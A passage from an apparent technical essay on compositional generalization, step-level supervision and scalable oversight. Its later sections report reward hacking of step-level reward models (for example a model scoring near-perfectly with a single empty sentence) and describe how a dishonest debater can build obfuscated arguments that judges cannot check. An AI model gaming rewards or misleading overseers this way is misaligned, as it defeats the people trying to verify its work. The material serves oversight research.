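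The amount of support also matters. With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, a GPT-2-style Transformer with eight layers learned much sooner to solve problems whose substitutions had support from several shared contexts. Accuracy on problems with little support improved late, even after 50,000 passes through the data. On problems out of reach, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. This is little evidence of the Transformer's limits, because no learner could have worked out the table entries those problems used, which training had never revealed.

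The theory is more informative about how much data pattern matching requires. If there are n symbols and the network needs k shared contexts before it treats two fragments as interchangeable, the required number of examples grows roughly as

nᶜ, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

For k = 2 the exponent is 2.25, and Chang and colleagues measured 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. For a chain of three steps the exponent was 2.58, which means doubling the symbols requires about six times as much data. The exponents stayed the same as the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models did not need less data.

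Some tasks are difficult even when the model has seen most combinations. In one version, x₂ affects the answer both through f₁ and directly through f₂, so two fragments with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also share x₂. The eight-layer model failed to generalize fully when trained on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. It reached 96% after 36,000 passes, but only by forming a separate version of the intermediate result for each value of x₂. In real work, one input often affects the answer in two ways like this. In the review of iron supplements, for instance, a study's size affects both how much its randomisation can be trusted and how much weight the study gets.

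Chang and colleagues used random tables to rule out most ways of generalizing other than substitution. In ordinary tasks, the same operation often occurs at several steps, and functions have regularities, such as a + b being equal to b + a. A model can use this repetition and these regularities to go beyond substitution, as the Llama model of Yuan and colleagues did when it solved most pairs of functions it had never combined. The results of Chang and colleagues therefore describe what happens when only substitution is available, and don't set a limit on what networks can do.

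### Adding up familiar pieces

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) derive limits on compositional generalization in kernel models. A kernel model turns each input into a fixed set of features and learns only a weight for each one. Very wide neural networks behave much like kernel models under some training conditions. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square.

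They prove that the model's output then has the form

f(x) = Σ f_J(z_J)

Here z_J is a component or a group of components from the input, and the sum covers every such group that occurred together in training. For an input with two components that training included, the output is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂). The last term can store any answer, so the model can memorise its training data perfectly. For an unseen pair there is no such term, and the output is just

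f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

This rules out some simple reasoning. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another. Training shows that A matches B, B matches C, D matches E, E matches F, and B does not match E. A person can infer that A matches C and D matches F, but that A does not match F and D does not match C. Let a positive output mean "match" and a negative one "no match". The model needs

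f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0

f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0

Adding the two inequalities in each line gives the same four terms, whose sum would have to be both above and below zero. No choice of values works, and more examples of the training pairs can't change this. A sum is enough for ranking, though, because the model can give each item a value and compare the values, as when A is larger than B and B is larger than C.

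Even when a sum would give the right answer, training may not find it. Suppose the task is to add two hidden values, and training includes only pairs in which at least one item comes from a set of p items. Under some symmetry conditions, the model's answers for all other pairs are the correct sums multiplied by

m = p × S / (1 + (p − 2) × S)

S measures how strongly the features represent single items rather than pairs, and is at most ½. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is two thirds, so the model answers 4 when the right answer is 6. With p = 4, m rises to about 0.89. The answers are too small because the model learns part of each sum from the specific pair it memorises, and that part is missing when the pair is new. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak, and found the same shrinkage in image networks that added the values of pictured digits or objects.

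They also found a shortcut that made networks worse than chance. In this task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer. Training omits every case where feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1. In the remaining cases, a network can ignore both features, answer "category 1" in context 1 and "category 2" in context 2, and be right two thirds of the time. This rule is always wrong in the omitted cases. The image networks did poorly on exactly those cases, although their training had included every feature in both contexts.

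The theory applies to learners with fixed features and has not been tested on large language models. Most neural networks change their features during training, and Lippl and Stachenfeld expect that some learning mechanisms can overcome the limits. A model can also avoid them by writing out the steps. If it writes "A matches B, and B matches C", it uses two pairs it has already seen and doesn't have to score the unseen pair directly.

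### Facts that meet only inside the network

A language model that answers immediately has to combine the parts within a single forward pass, which is one run of the input through its layers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), Mikita Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B, on invented facts. One document might name a person's spouse, and another might give the city where that spouse was born. The models learned each fact but failed to name the spouse's birthplace when asked about the person without written steps. They succeeded if they could write the spouse's name first, or if both facts appeared in the same document.

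A likely reason is that the network has to find the spouse's name in an early layer and then use it to look up the city in a later one. If training has stored the city only in the early layers, the network finds the name too late to use it for the look-up. Training on the separate documents doesn't reward storing the city in later layers as well, since each document needs only one look-up.

The models did better when one fact was invented and the other was one they had learned in pretraining. Complete failure with two invented facts therefore doesn't mean that a model of this size can't combine facts internally. Well-known facts appear in many contexts, including some that require combining them with other facts.

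*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tracked how this ability developed in Transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts. The models first memorised answers, then learned to combine facts that had appeared in combined questions, and only later used facts that had not. Training on single facts sped up learning but was not necessary for it. Whether the models could use a fact as the second step depended on whether training had included combined questions with that fact in that position. This agrees with the results for string functions, where models used a function more reliably if training had included it in combinations.

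Frontier models have become much better at combining facts they know well. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* reports that Gemini 3 Pro (size unpublished) answered about 60% of questions that combine two facts and about a third of those that combine three. GPT-4 answered only about 10% of the two-fact questions. All the models were close to chance with four facts. These results weaken the older view that scaling does little to help models combine facts internally, but newer models also differ in their training data, so size may not be the cause. The results also don't show that a model could combine two facts it had learned only from separate documents.

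Writing out the steps removes most of the difficulty because the model can read the intermediate result as part of its input. Each step is then a single look-up, like the ones in training, and the model can use the same stored fact at any point in the chain. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, written steps reduced the exponent for three-step chains from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of symbols required about 3.4 times as much data instead of six times. The exponents for chains of two, three and five steps became nearly identical. Theorists have also proved that supervising intermediate steps can make some tasks much easier to learn.

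Writing out the steps improved accuracy but did not fully solve the version of the task in which one symbol affects the answer twice. The model still represented the intermediate result differently depending on that symbol, because the written result alone was too little evidence for it to learn to treat those cases alike.

### Models that overlook the combination

A model also has to identify a task as a combination, and examples of the parts can make this harder. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with examples in the prompt and no further training. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each with its opposite", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means "swap them", so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". "* Rich Humble #" combines both operations, so the answer is "Proud Poor".

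The prompts mixed examples of each part with a few examples of the combination. Adding examples of the combination raised accuracy, but adding examples of the parts usually lowered it. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per part rose from 2 to 30.

The models often performed only one of the two operations, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. They seemed to match the question to the examples that looked most similar, mainly by the symbols. When Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols in the combined examples and questions with unrelated ones, extra examples of the individual operations had little effect. The models could no longer confuse these with the combined examples, but they also made almost no use of the individual operations.

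Writing out the steps didn't always prevent the mistake. For "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as the first step. In the second step it should only have swapped the words, but it applied the rule for the whole task, reversing their meanings again and answering "Respect Grow".

Liu and colleagues then labelled every example with the step it belonged to. An example of swapping became "Step 1: ???, Step 2: Sad Less #, Step 3: Less Sad", where the question marks stand for the missing part of the solution. The table shows average percentage accuracy over nine tasks, with 30 examples of each part and two of the combination.

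| Model (parameters) | Answers only | Steps written out | Steps labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (13 billion) | 56.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral (8 × 7 billion) | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled (70 billion) | 71.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 |

The two newest large models gained about 15 points from ordinary written steps, and labels added little or nothing. For the older models, the examples of parts were usually useful only with labels. The problem may therefore be shrinking as models improve. Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.

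Their theory explains why the labels help. The number of examples a learner needs grows in proportion to the number of steps if it treats the whole task as one unknown function, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps if it knows which step each example illustrates. A supervisor who splits a task usually knows where each part belongs, and can include that information in the training examples with almost no extra work.

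## When supervising intermediate steps makes a whole task learnable

For some tasks, a network learns nothing unless it is trained with labels for the intermediate steps. The standard example is *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. In the hard version, only some positions count, and the network has to work out from examples which positions those are.

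In a parity task, a learner must say whether the number of 1s at certain unknown positions in a string is odd or even. If those positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8, the answer for 10110100 is "odd", because they hold 0, 1, 0 and 0. A learner that has found only positions 2, 3 and 5, and answers with their parity, is right whenever position 8 holds a 0, which is half the time. A learner that has found none of the positions is also right half the time. Because finding three of the four positions doesn't raise accuracy, a learner that improves little by little has no gains in accuracy to guide it.

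### Why the final answer gives almost no signal

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. The training program works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the average error, makes that change and repeats. The full set of changes is the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, asked how much the gradient depends on the rule that the network is supposed to learn. With d positions there are 2ᵈ possible parity rules, and they proved that

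variance of the gradient across rules ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters.

The proof uses the fact that any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so their answers are uncorrelated. The gradient depends on the rule only through the correlation between the rule's answers and a pattern set by the network's current parameters. One pattern can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated rules. With 8 positions, the available correlation is split among 256 rules. With 30 positions, it is split among more than a billion, so the gradient is practically the same whichever rule is right.

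In the experiment, a network with one hidden layer did no better than chance at around 30 positions. The bound applies to networks of any design, so a deeper or wider one would have the same problem. The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing which positions count, since a suitable network can learn the task when they all do.

### Labels for the partial results

Now suppose the supervisor also labels some partial results. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, pair up the positions that count, then pair up the results, and continue until one result is left. With 1 for odd and 0 for even, the example becomes:

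1. Positions 2 and 3 hold 0 and 1, so the first label is 1.
2. Positions 5 and 8 hold 0 and 0, so the second label is 0.
3. The first two labels are 1 and 0, so the final answer is 1.

The network trains on the string followed by the labels 1, 0, 1, and learns to predict each label from everything before it. The first label depends on only two positions. A string of 8 has 28 pairs of positions and 70 sets of four, so the labels don't narrow the search much. A string of 32 has 496 pairs but about 601 million sets of sixteen, so the labels narrow the search far more.

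Each step is also a simple function. If s is the sum of two bits, then

2s² − 4s + 1

equals 1 when the bits are the same (s is 0 or 2) and −1 when they differ (s is 1). A network can learn a quadratic like this far more easily than a function of sixteen bits at once.

Wies and colleagues tested this on a Transformer the size of BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. With 32 positions, the model learned nothing in more than 2 million training steps when it was trained only on final answers. It learned the task easily when the partial results were also labelled.

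Training on the parts in isolation would not have helped here. A part task would be to decide whether the sum of two given bits, such as 0 and 1, is odd. There are only four cases, and a model could master them without learning which positions count. In the notation of He and colleagues, the skill is trivial and all the difficulty is in ψ, which selects the inputs. The labelled examples train ψ because they present the steps in order within the whole task, and the network has to find each step's inputs itself. They also contain every interface of the whole task, as the local-witness condition requires. Parity is therefore a strong argument for supervising the steps of a whole task, but not for training on them separately.

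### Early experiments with images

Researchers had seen the same effect in image recognition before anyone had a theory of it. In *Knowledge Matters* (2013), Gülçehre and Bengio trained networks to tell whether three small shapes in a picture were all the same. According to *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018), ordinary networks got 50% right, no better than guessing. A network built in two stages, with extra training on which shape was where, got 93.3% right on the test set.

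Gülçehre and Bengio blamed local minima, settings of the parameters that no small change can improve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ran a similar experiment but reached a different conclusion. Each of their images showed one straight line, sloping up or down. The network received k images and had to give the parity of the slopes. They trained one version only on that final answer (end-to-end training) and gave the other a label for the slope in each image as well.

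End-to-end training worked for one or two images but failed completely for three, even with 20,000 training steps. The version with slope labels learned the task in 2,500 steps. The researchers measured the gradient at the start of end-to-end training and found that, with three images, its useful part was tiny compared with the random variation between examples. Training failed because the gradient provided almost no information about how to update the network, not because the network was stuck.

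Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, found a similar collapse after stacking extra trainable modules on a network that recognised handwritten digits. With one extra module, accuracy was nearly 99%. With two, only 3 of 10 runs learned to classify all the digits. With three, only 1 run did, and with four, none did.

However, a network's failure to learn a task without step labels doesn't prove that the task requires them. The 2018 paper completely solved the three-shapes problem from final answers alone, using newer training techniques. The networks in these experiments were also small and trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model may already have learned many of the steps.

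### The theorem and its conditions

Wies and colleagues turned the advantage of step labels into a theorem. It concerns yes-or-no problems of size d, and compares running times that are polynomial in d, such as d², with ones that grow exponentially, such as 2ᵈ. There is a problem for which both of these hold:

- With labels for the steps, a simple network gets its error rate as low as anyone likes after a polynomial number of updates.
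- Without them, every polynomial-time learning method does barely better than guessing.

The positive half has three conditions. The number of steps must be polynomial in d. Each step may depend on only a constant number of earlier results or input bits, because the resources needed to learn a step grow exponentially with the number of things it depends on. The supervisor must label every step during training. In principle, any polynomial-time computation could meet these conditions, since it can run on a circuit of simple logic gates. But the labels would then be the outputs of single gates, and someone would have to know the circuit to provide them.

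During training, the network is always given the correct earlier results, while at test time it has to use its own. If it would make no mistake at any step when given correct results, its own results are correct too. The error on the final answer is therefore at most the sum of the errors on the steps. This sum is T × ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the average error per step, which matches the best case of the coverage bound. Training on complete, labelled solutions gives that ideal coverage automatically, because every step appears as often in training as it does in whole tasks.

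The theorem applies to a very wide recurrent network in which training adjusts only one set of weights. It assumes that the test problems are the same size and kind as the training problems, so it does not address length generalization. The parity proof uses a number of labels proportional to d, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few would be enough. The theorem also does not show which practical tasks need step labels.

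For oversight, the theorem's main limitation is that the supervisor has to know the steps. To label the parity of positions 2 and 3 as a useful partial result, the supervisor must already know that those positions affect the answer. Anyone who can supply all the labels could also reach the answer by following them. The theorem therefore fits work that is too long for people better than work that nobody has a method for.

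### What the hardness results assume

The negative half of the theorem comes in several versions, which rest on different foundations.

For parity, Wies and colleagues use the gradient bound from 2017, which is proved without relying on a conjecture. But it applies only to methods that follow the average gradient with limited precision. As they acknowledge, stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parity efficiently from a specially constructed starting point. Parity is hard to learn with the usual way of training networks, but a computer can learn it easily using ordinary algebra. Each labelled string is an equation whose unknowns are the positions that count, and slightly more than d strings are usually enough to solve for them.

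To cover every polynomial-time learner, Wies and colleagues need other problems and an unproved assumption. One option is the cryptographic assumption that some functions are quick to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. A learner that could predict such a function from examples would break the encryption built on it. If the intermediate steps are labelled, the learner sees what the key does at every gate, and the function is no longer hard to learn. The other option is Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's 2016 assumption that no polynomial-time method can reliably recognise random K-SAT formulas, a type of logic formula, as impossible to satisfy.

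Both assumptions rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, and neither relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a basic type of logic problem, takes exponential time. An algorithm that beat exponential time without being polynomial would therefore not refute them. Both would fail if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, but whether P equals NP is still unknown.

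### How much information outcome labels contain

The algebraic method shows that final answers contain enough information to learn parity. *Statistical* difficulty, which is how many labelled examples a learner needs if it has unlimited time, is easy to confuse with *computational* difficulty, which is how long the learner takes to find the rule once it has those examples.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that in RL the statistical advantage of step labels is modest. They assume that the total reward for a solution is the sum of rewards for its steps, and that the supervisor reveals only the total. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts. The learner can then use any RL method designed for step rewards. Leaving out a term for the desired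 confidence, the error in judging a new way of solving the task is at most proportional to

H^1.5 × √(C × log R / n)

Here H is the number of steps, R is the number of candidate reward rules, and n is the number of solutions with known totals. C measures coverage, defined as the largest ratio of how often the new method takes an action in some situation to how often the data include that action in that situation. For a fixed error, and with everything else the same, doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of solutions needed by at most eight, so the number needed grows far more slowly than exponentially.

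A learner could get the total score of every solution right while rating the first half 10 points too high and the second half 10 points too low. Jia and colleagues show that such errors do little harm if many solutions pass through the same situation. If the first-half error varied between the routes into that situation, no single second-half error could cancel it on all of them, and some totals would be wrong. Any error that leaves the totals right must therefore be nearly the same on every route, so it also cancels in new solutions.

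This argument is weakest for language models. When a model writes a solution one token at a time, its situation is all the text so far, so two different solutions almost never share a situation. Jia and colleagues note that covering situations well then amounts to covering whole solutions well, and C can grow exponentially with length. The theorem is more useful for a robot, or for a program that tracks a small state such as a position on a board.

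The result of Jia and colleagues is also statistical, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem of Wies and colleagues. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step labels comes from the limits of training algorithms. If they are right, step labels mainly save computation, and a better algorithm could reduce the need for them. For now, developers train networks by gradient descent, so they still face the computational difficulty.

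A supervisor can sometimes derive step labels from outcome labels by having a model try to finish the task many times from before and after a step. The change in the model's success rate becomes the step's reward. If 30% of attempts succeed from before the step and 50% from after it, the step's reward is 0.2. Jia and colleagues prove that maximising such rewards leads to the best solution of the original task, whichever model makes the attempts, provided the estimates are accurate. Using the 50% alone as the reward can lead to a worse solution. Developers use similar estimates to train step-level reward models. But if every attempt fails, both success rates are zero, and so is the reward for every step.

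### Whole tasks that earn no reward at first

RL on hard tasks often starts with almost no reward. Sometimes continued training is enough. Researchers have seen models stay near zero reward on new kinds of coding problem for a long time, then climb abruptly to near-perfect accuracy. Rewarding partial progress is a more dependable way to start.

In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a model called the proposer explores a simulated environment, invents a task and carries it out. Along the way it records checkpoints, such as picking up an object it will later move. A second model, the solver, attempts the same task without seeing the checkpoints. It receives a reward of 1 if it finishes the task and, if it fails, a reward equal to the fraction of checkpoints it reached.

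With an outcome reward, a group of attempts that all fail teaches the solver nothing. With checkpoints, this happens only if every failed attempt reaches the same number of them, which has probability

Σ qⱼᴳ

where G is the number of attempts and qⱼ is the chance that a failed attempt reaches exactly j checkpoints. Suppose 70% of failed attempts reach none, 20% reach one and 10% reach two. In a group of eight failures, the chance of learning nothing drops from 100% to about 6%.

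The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in household, science and phone-app simulations. The first two columns are for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the last is for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion.

| How the proposer made training tasks | ALFWorld (household) | ScienceWorld (science) | AppWorld (apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without acting in the environment | 59.3 | 4.8 | 29.5 |
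| By carrying them out first | 65.7 | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| By carrying them out and recording checkpoints | 84.3 | 42.9 | 59.7 |

The full system also beat the strongest other method that trains without human-written tasks, by 18.7, 7.2 and 7.7 points. RL on human-written tasks still did better, though only slightly on AppWorld, where it scored 62.7%.

Checkpoints added 14 to 19 points, and on AppWorld the gain came mostly from the most complex tasks, as one would expect if outcome rewards fail there. By the end, about 22% of attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% without checkpoints. But the checkpoints also changed which tasks the proposer invented, and Liu, Belli and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of the finer rewards. A program, not a person, judged each checkpoint by comparing the state of the environment with a saved copy, which is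 possible in a simulator but not in a security review.

Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, divide up a reward that the model has already earned. Consider two attempts at a science experiment that each earn 0.4. One fails to gather the right items, while the other gathers them and misreads the result. Ordinary RL treats the attempts alike. In the new method, the model grades each attempt from 1 to 5 on a fixed list of subtasks, and the reward is divided in proportion to the grade minus 1. If the first attempt gets 1 for gathering and 5 for interpretation, and the second gets the reverse, the shares are:

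| | Gathering | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second attempt | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second attempt scores 0.2 above average on gathering and 0.2 below average on interpretation. Training then reinforces what the model wrote around the turn that decided the gathering score and discourages what it wrote around the turn that decided the interpretation score.

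With Qwen3-4B, this raised the score by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld and 9.8 on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, compared with ordinary RL. On two information-search tasks, the difference was within the noise. The method also let the model reflect on failures and retry them, so dividing the reward may not account for the whole gain. Because the shares always add up to the original reward, an attempt that earns zero has nothing to divide. The method therefore makes better use of partial success but, unlike checkpoints, can't create a training signal when the original reward provides none.

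In both systems, the model attempts the whole task and earns credit for subtasks along the way. Their results, like the parity result, support supervising subtasks as part of the whole task.

### When the supplied steps don't fit

Step labels can be correct and still not make the task easier to learn. For the string 10110100, a supervisor could label whether the first half has more ones than the second. That label is true and easy to check, but the final answer still depends on all four hidden positions, so the hard step is no easier to learn. By the theorem, labels help only if no remaining step depends on many values at once.

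Terzolo and colleagues met this problem in practice, needing several attempts to write a list of subtasks for each environment. Lists of general abilities, such as "reasoning" and "tool use", worked badly because the model traced all of them to the same turn, so the method had little to separate. Lists of stages of the work, such as planning a search and then extracting evidence, worked better. A list that separates little mostly wastes training time. Dividing the reward brought no clear gain on the two search tasks, yet it made each training step 64% longer on one and 126% longer on the other.

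Steps can also be too small. *StructRL* (2026), which trains robots on long tasks, reports that performance degrades when tasks are split too finely. Pushkin and Abbé found a similar effect when the steps were single moves in Checkers Jumping.

A worse mismatch occurs when the model could solve the task by a different route. If the supervisor rewards only the expected steps, a correct solution that skips them receives less reward than a failed attempt that follows them. Explorer-Zero avoids this by giving the full reward to any attempt that completes the task, whichever checkpoints it missed. However, until the first success, unsuitable checkpoints could still steer the model away from a route that would have worked.

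Letting a model choose the steps creates the opposite risk. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), one network proposes subgoals for a program and another writes code to meet them. When the researchers removed the training on correct subgoals and kept only the reward, 2% to 9% of the proposed decompositions were correct. The reward still kept rising, and on one set of training tasks the second network succeeded 58% to 60% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% before. The system solved fewer than 20% of new tasks. The evaluation covered a single training run, but it shows that a decomposition can earn reward without capturing the structure of the task.

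## Whether correct verdicts on parts give a correct verdict on the whole

The total reward for parts of a task can keep rising while the whole task fails, even if every part is judged correctly. Suppose a supervisor gives a robot one point for every step towards a door. The supervisor judges each step correctly, but the rule for totalling the points lets the robot score more by stepping back and forth than by going through the door.

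### Step rewards that don't change the best policy

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards can be added to a task without changing which policy earns the highest total reward. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation.

Klassen (2016) gives an example in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with a goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row costs 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100, so the direct ride from the first position earns 97. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move to the right along the row. A move right now earns 2 points and a move left still costs 1, so every round trip between two positions earns 1 point. A bicycle that rides back and forth for long enough earns more than one that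 goes straight to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had this problem in a more complicated bicycle task. They rewarded driving towards the goal without punishing driving away from it, and the bicycle went in circles around its starting point.

The remedy is to take the 3 points back whenever the bicycle moves left. A round trip then costs 2 points, as it did originally. In general, the designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and sets the extra reward for moving from s to s′ at

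extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count fully and smaller if they count for less. In the example γ is 1, and the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9. On any route, the potential of each position in between is added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards add up to

Φ(end) − Φ(start)

All routes between the same two points receive the same extra total, so the addition can't change which of them is best. With a smaller γ, the terms in between cancel in the same way. Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the original rewards, may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment.

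A potential can rise when the agent reaches a subgoal, such as collecting the next flag in a series that must be collected in order. The success-rate rewards of Jia and colleagues also have the safe form. Their potential is the chance of finishing the task from the current point.

The theorem's guarantee assumes a reward that already measures the whole task. A task beyond human scale may have no such reward, and the model may be trained on step rewards alone. If these have the safe form and γ is 1, they add up to the potential of the finished work minus a constant. The result then depends on how well the supervisor can rate finished work, which splitting the task was supposed to make unnecessary.

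### Step-level reward models in mathematics

Process supervision is convenient to test in mathematics because an answer key shows whether the whole solution worked. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for word problems. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues introduced PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels for single steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) cites both as evidence that step feedback improves reasoning more than outcome feedback does. But the PRM800K labels covered only 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem.

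Because human labels are expensive, researchers use them to train a *step-level reward model*, which estimates whether each step of a new solution is correct. Researchers first used these models mainly to pick the best of several finished solutions. Using one as the reward in RL is riskier, because training reinforces anything that scores well, including mistakes the reward model misses.

The rule for combining the scores can also create loopholes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward equal to the logarithm of the estimated probability that a step is correct. A step that is certainly correct gets 0, and any doubtful step gets a negative reward. If these rewards are added up, a solution that makes no claims scores 0, the highest possible total.

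Averaging has the opposite weakness. In one of the rules that Rahman and colleagues tried, the reward model marks k of n steps as correct and gives an overall verdict y, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The reward is

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

An incorrect solution with two correct steps and one wrong step scores 0.27. Adding seven trivial but correct steps raises the score to 0.36, although the solution is no better.

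Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition problems, using only scores from one of two step-level reward models. With both, the reward climbed close to its maximum while accuracy stayed near zero. One reward model estimated the chance of success, and training against it produced elaborate but flawed solutions. The other checked each step for errors, and the reward was the score of the worst step. The model trained against it answered every problem with a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a correct verdict on every step gave a top score to a worthless solution. The problems were probably too hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the experiment shows that rewards can rise without progress but doesn't show that step rewards prevent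 it.

Rahman and colleagues had more success when the reward model checked each step and then gave one verdict on the whole solution. Only that verdict determined the reward. They built this 14-billion-parameter reward model without human labels or an answer key. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each training solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. They then used the reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

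| Reward in RL | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No RL | 34.5 |
| Final answer matches the key | 43.9 |
| Verdict after checking the steps | 44.1 |
| Verdict after explaining each check | 47.4 |

The best verdicts outperformed the answer key, possibly because grading by the key also rewards right answers reached by bad reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding final answers teaches models to guess an answer and check it instead of deriving it. Answer keys can also mislead checkers. Rahman and colleagues found that a checker who knew the correct answer tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that reached it and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't.

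Even so, the models found ways to exploit these rewards during training, and Rahman and colleagues had to add countermeasures. Another approach is to combine step scores with a test of the outcome. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a method for programming in which the reward for the reasoning depends on the result of running the code. This protects against empty or padded solutions, but only for tasks that have such a test.

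### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge. Training rewards the winner, so each debater has a reason to look for errors the judge would miss. In the recursive version, one debater supports its answer with several subclaims, and the opponent picks one to challenge. The first debater then splits that subclaim further, and so on until they dispute something a person can check.

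*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. The opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The debate then narrows to a single step in that function, to the library it calls, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

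Early results from debate training are encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. When a single model trained on the judge's rewards, the rewards kept rising, but true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate worked better than a single AI adviser only when the judge's own ability was above a certain level.

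Recursive debate checks just one path through an argument, so it works only if the opponent can tell which path leads to the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

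One of their examples is the claim that RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography, has no smaller prime factors. A fast test shows that the claim is false without finding any factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two subclaims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number, which is far harder than testing whether it is prime.

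Formal logic provides a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both

A

if A, then F

If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the second assertion is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false premise is always true. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and neither debater knows which. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, with two more. Ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, so checking one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

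Honest arguments can look much the same. They may also be long, and a single error may ruin them. In the physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a small claim to side with the honest debater. An expert might find a dishonest argument suspicious but be unable to tell the judge why, because the suspicion comes from experience with many similar problems.

The discussion of Barnes and Christiano's post extends the problem to iterated amplification, where an obfuscated argument corresponds to splitting a question into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. If the model's answers are plausible, such a split can look like a good one with correct answers.

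It is unclear how common the problem is outside physics, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted for arguments that are either small enough for random checks to find an error or robust enough to survive a few errors.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol for the robust kind. One AI, the prover, defends an answer, and a second, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is. A round works like this:

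1. The prover splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on each other.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
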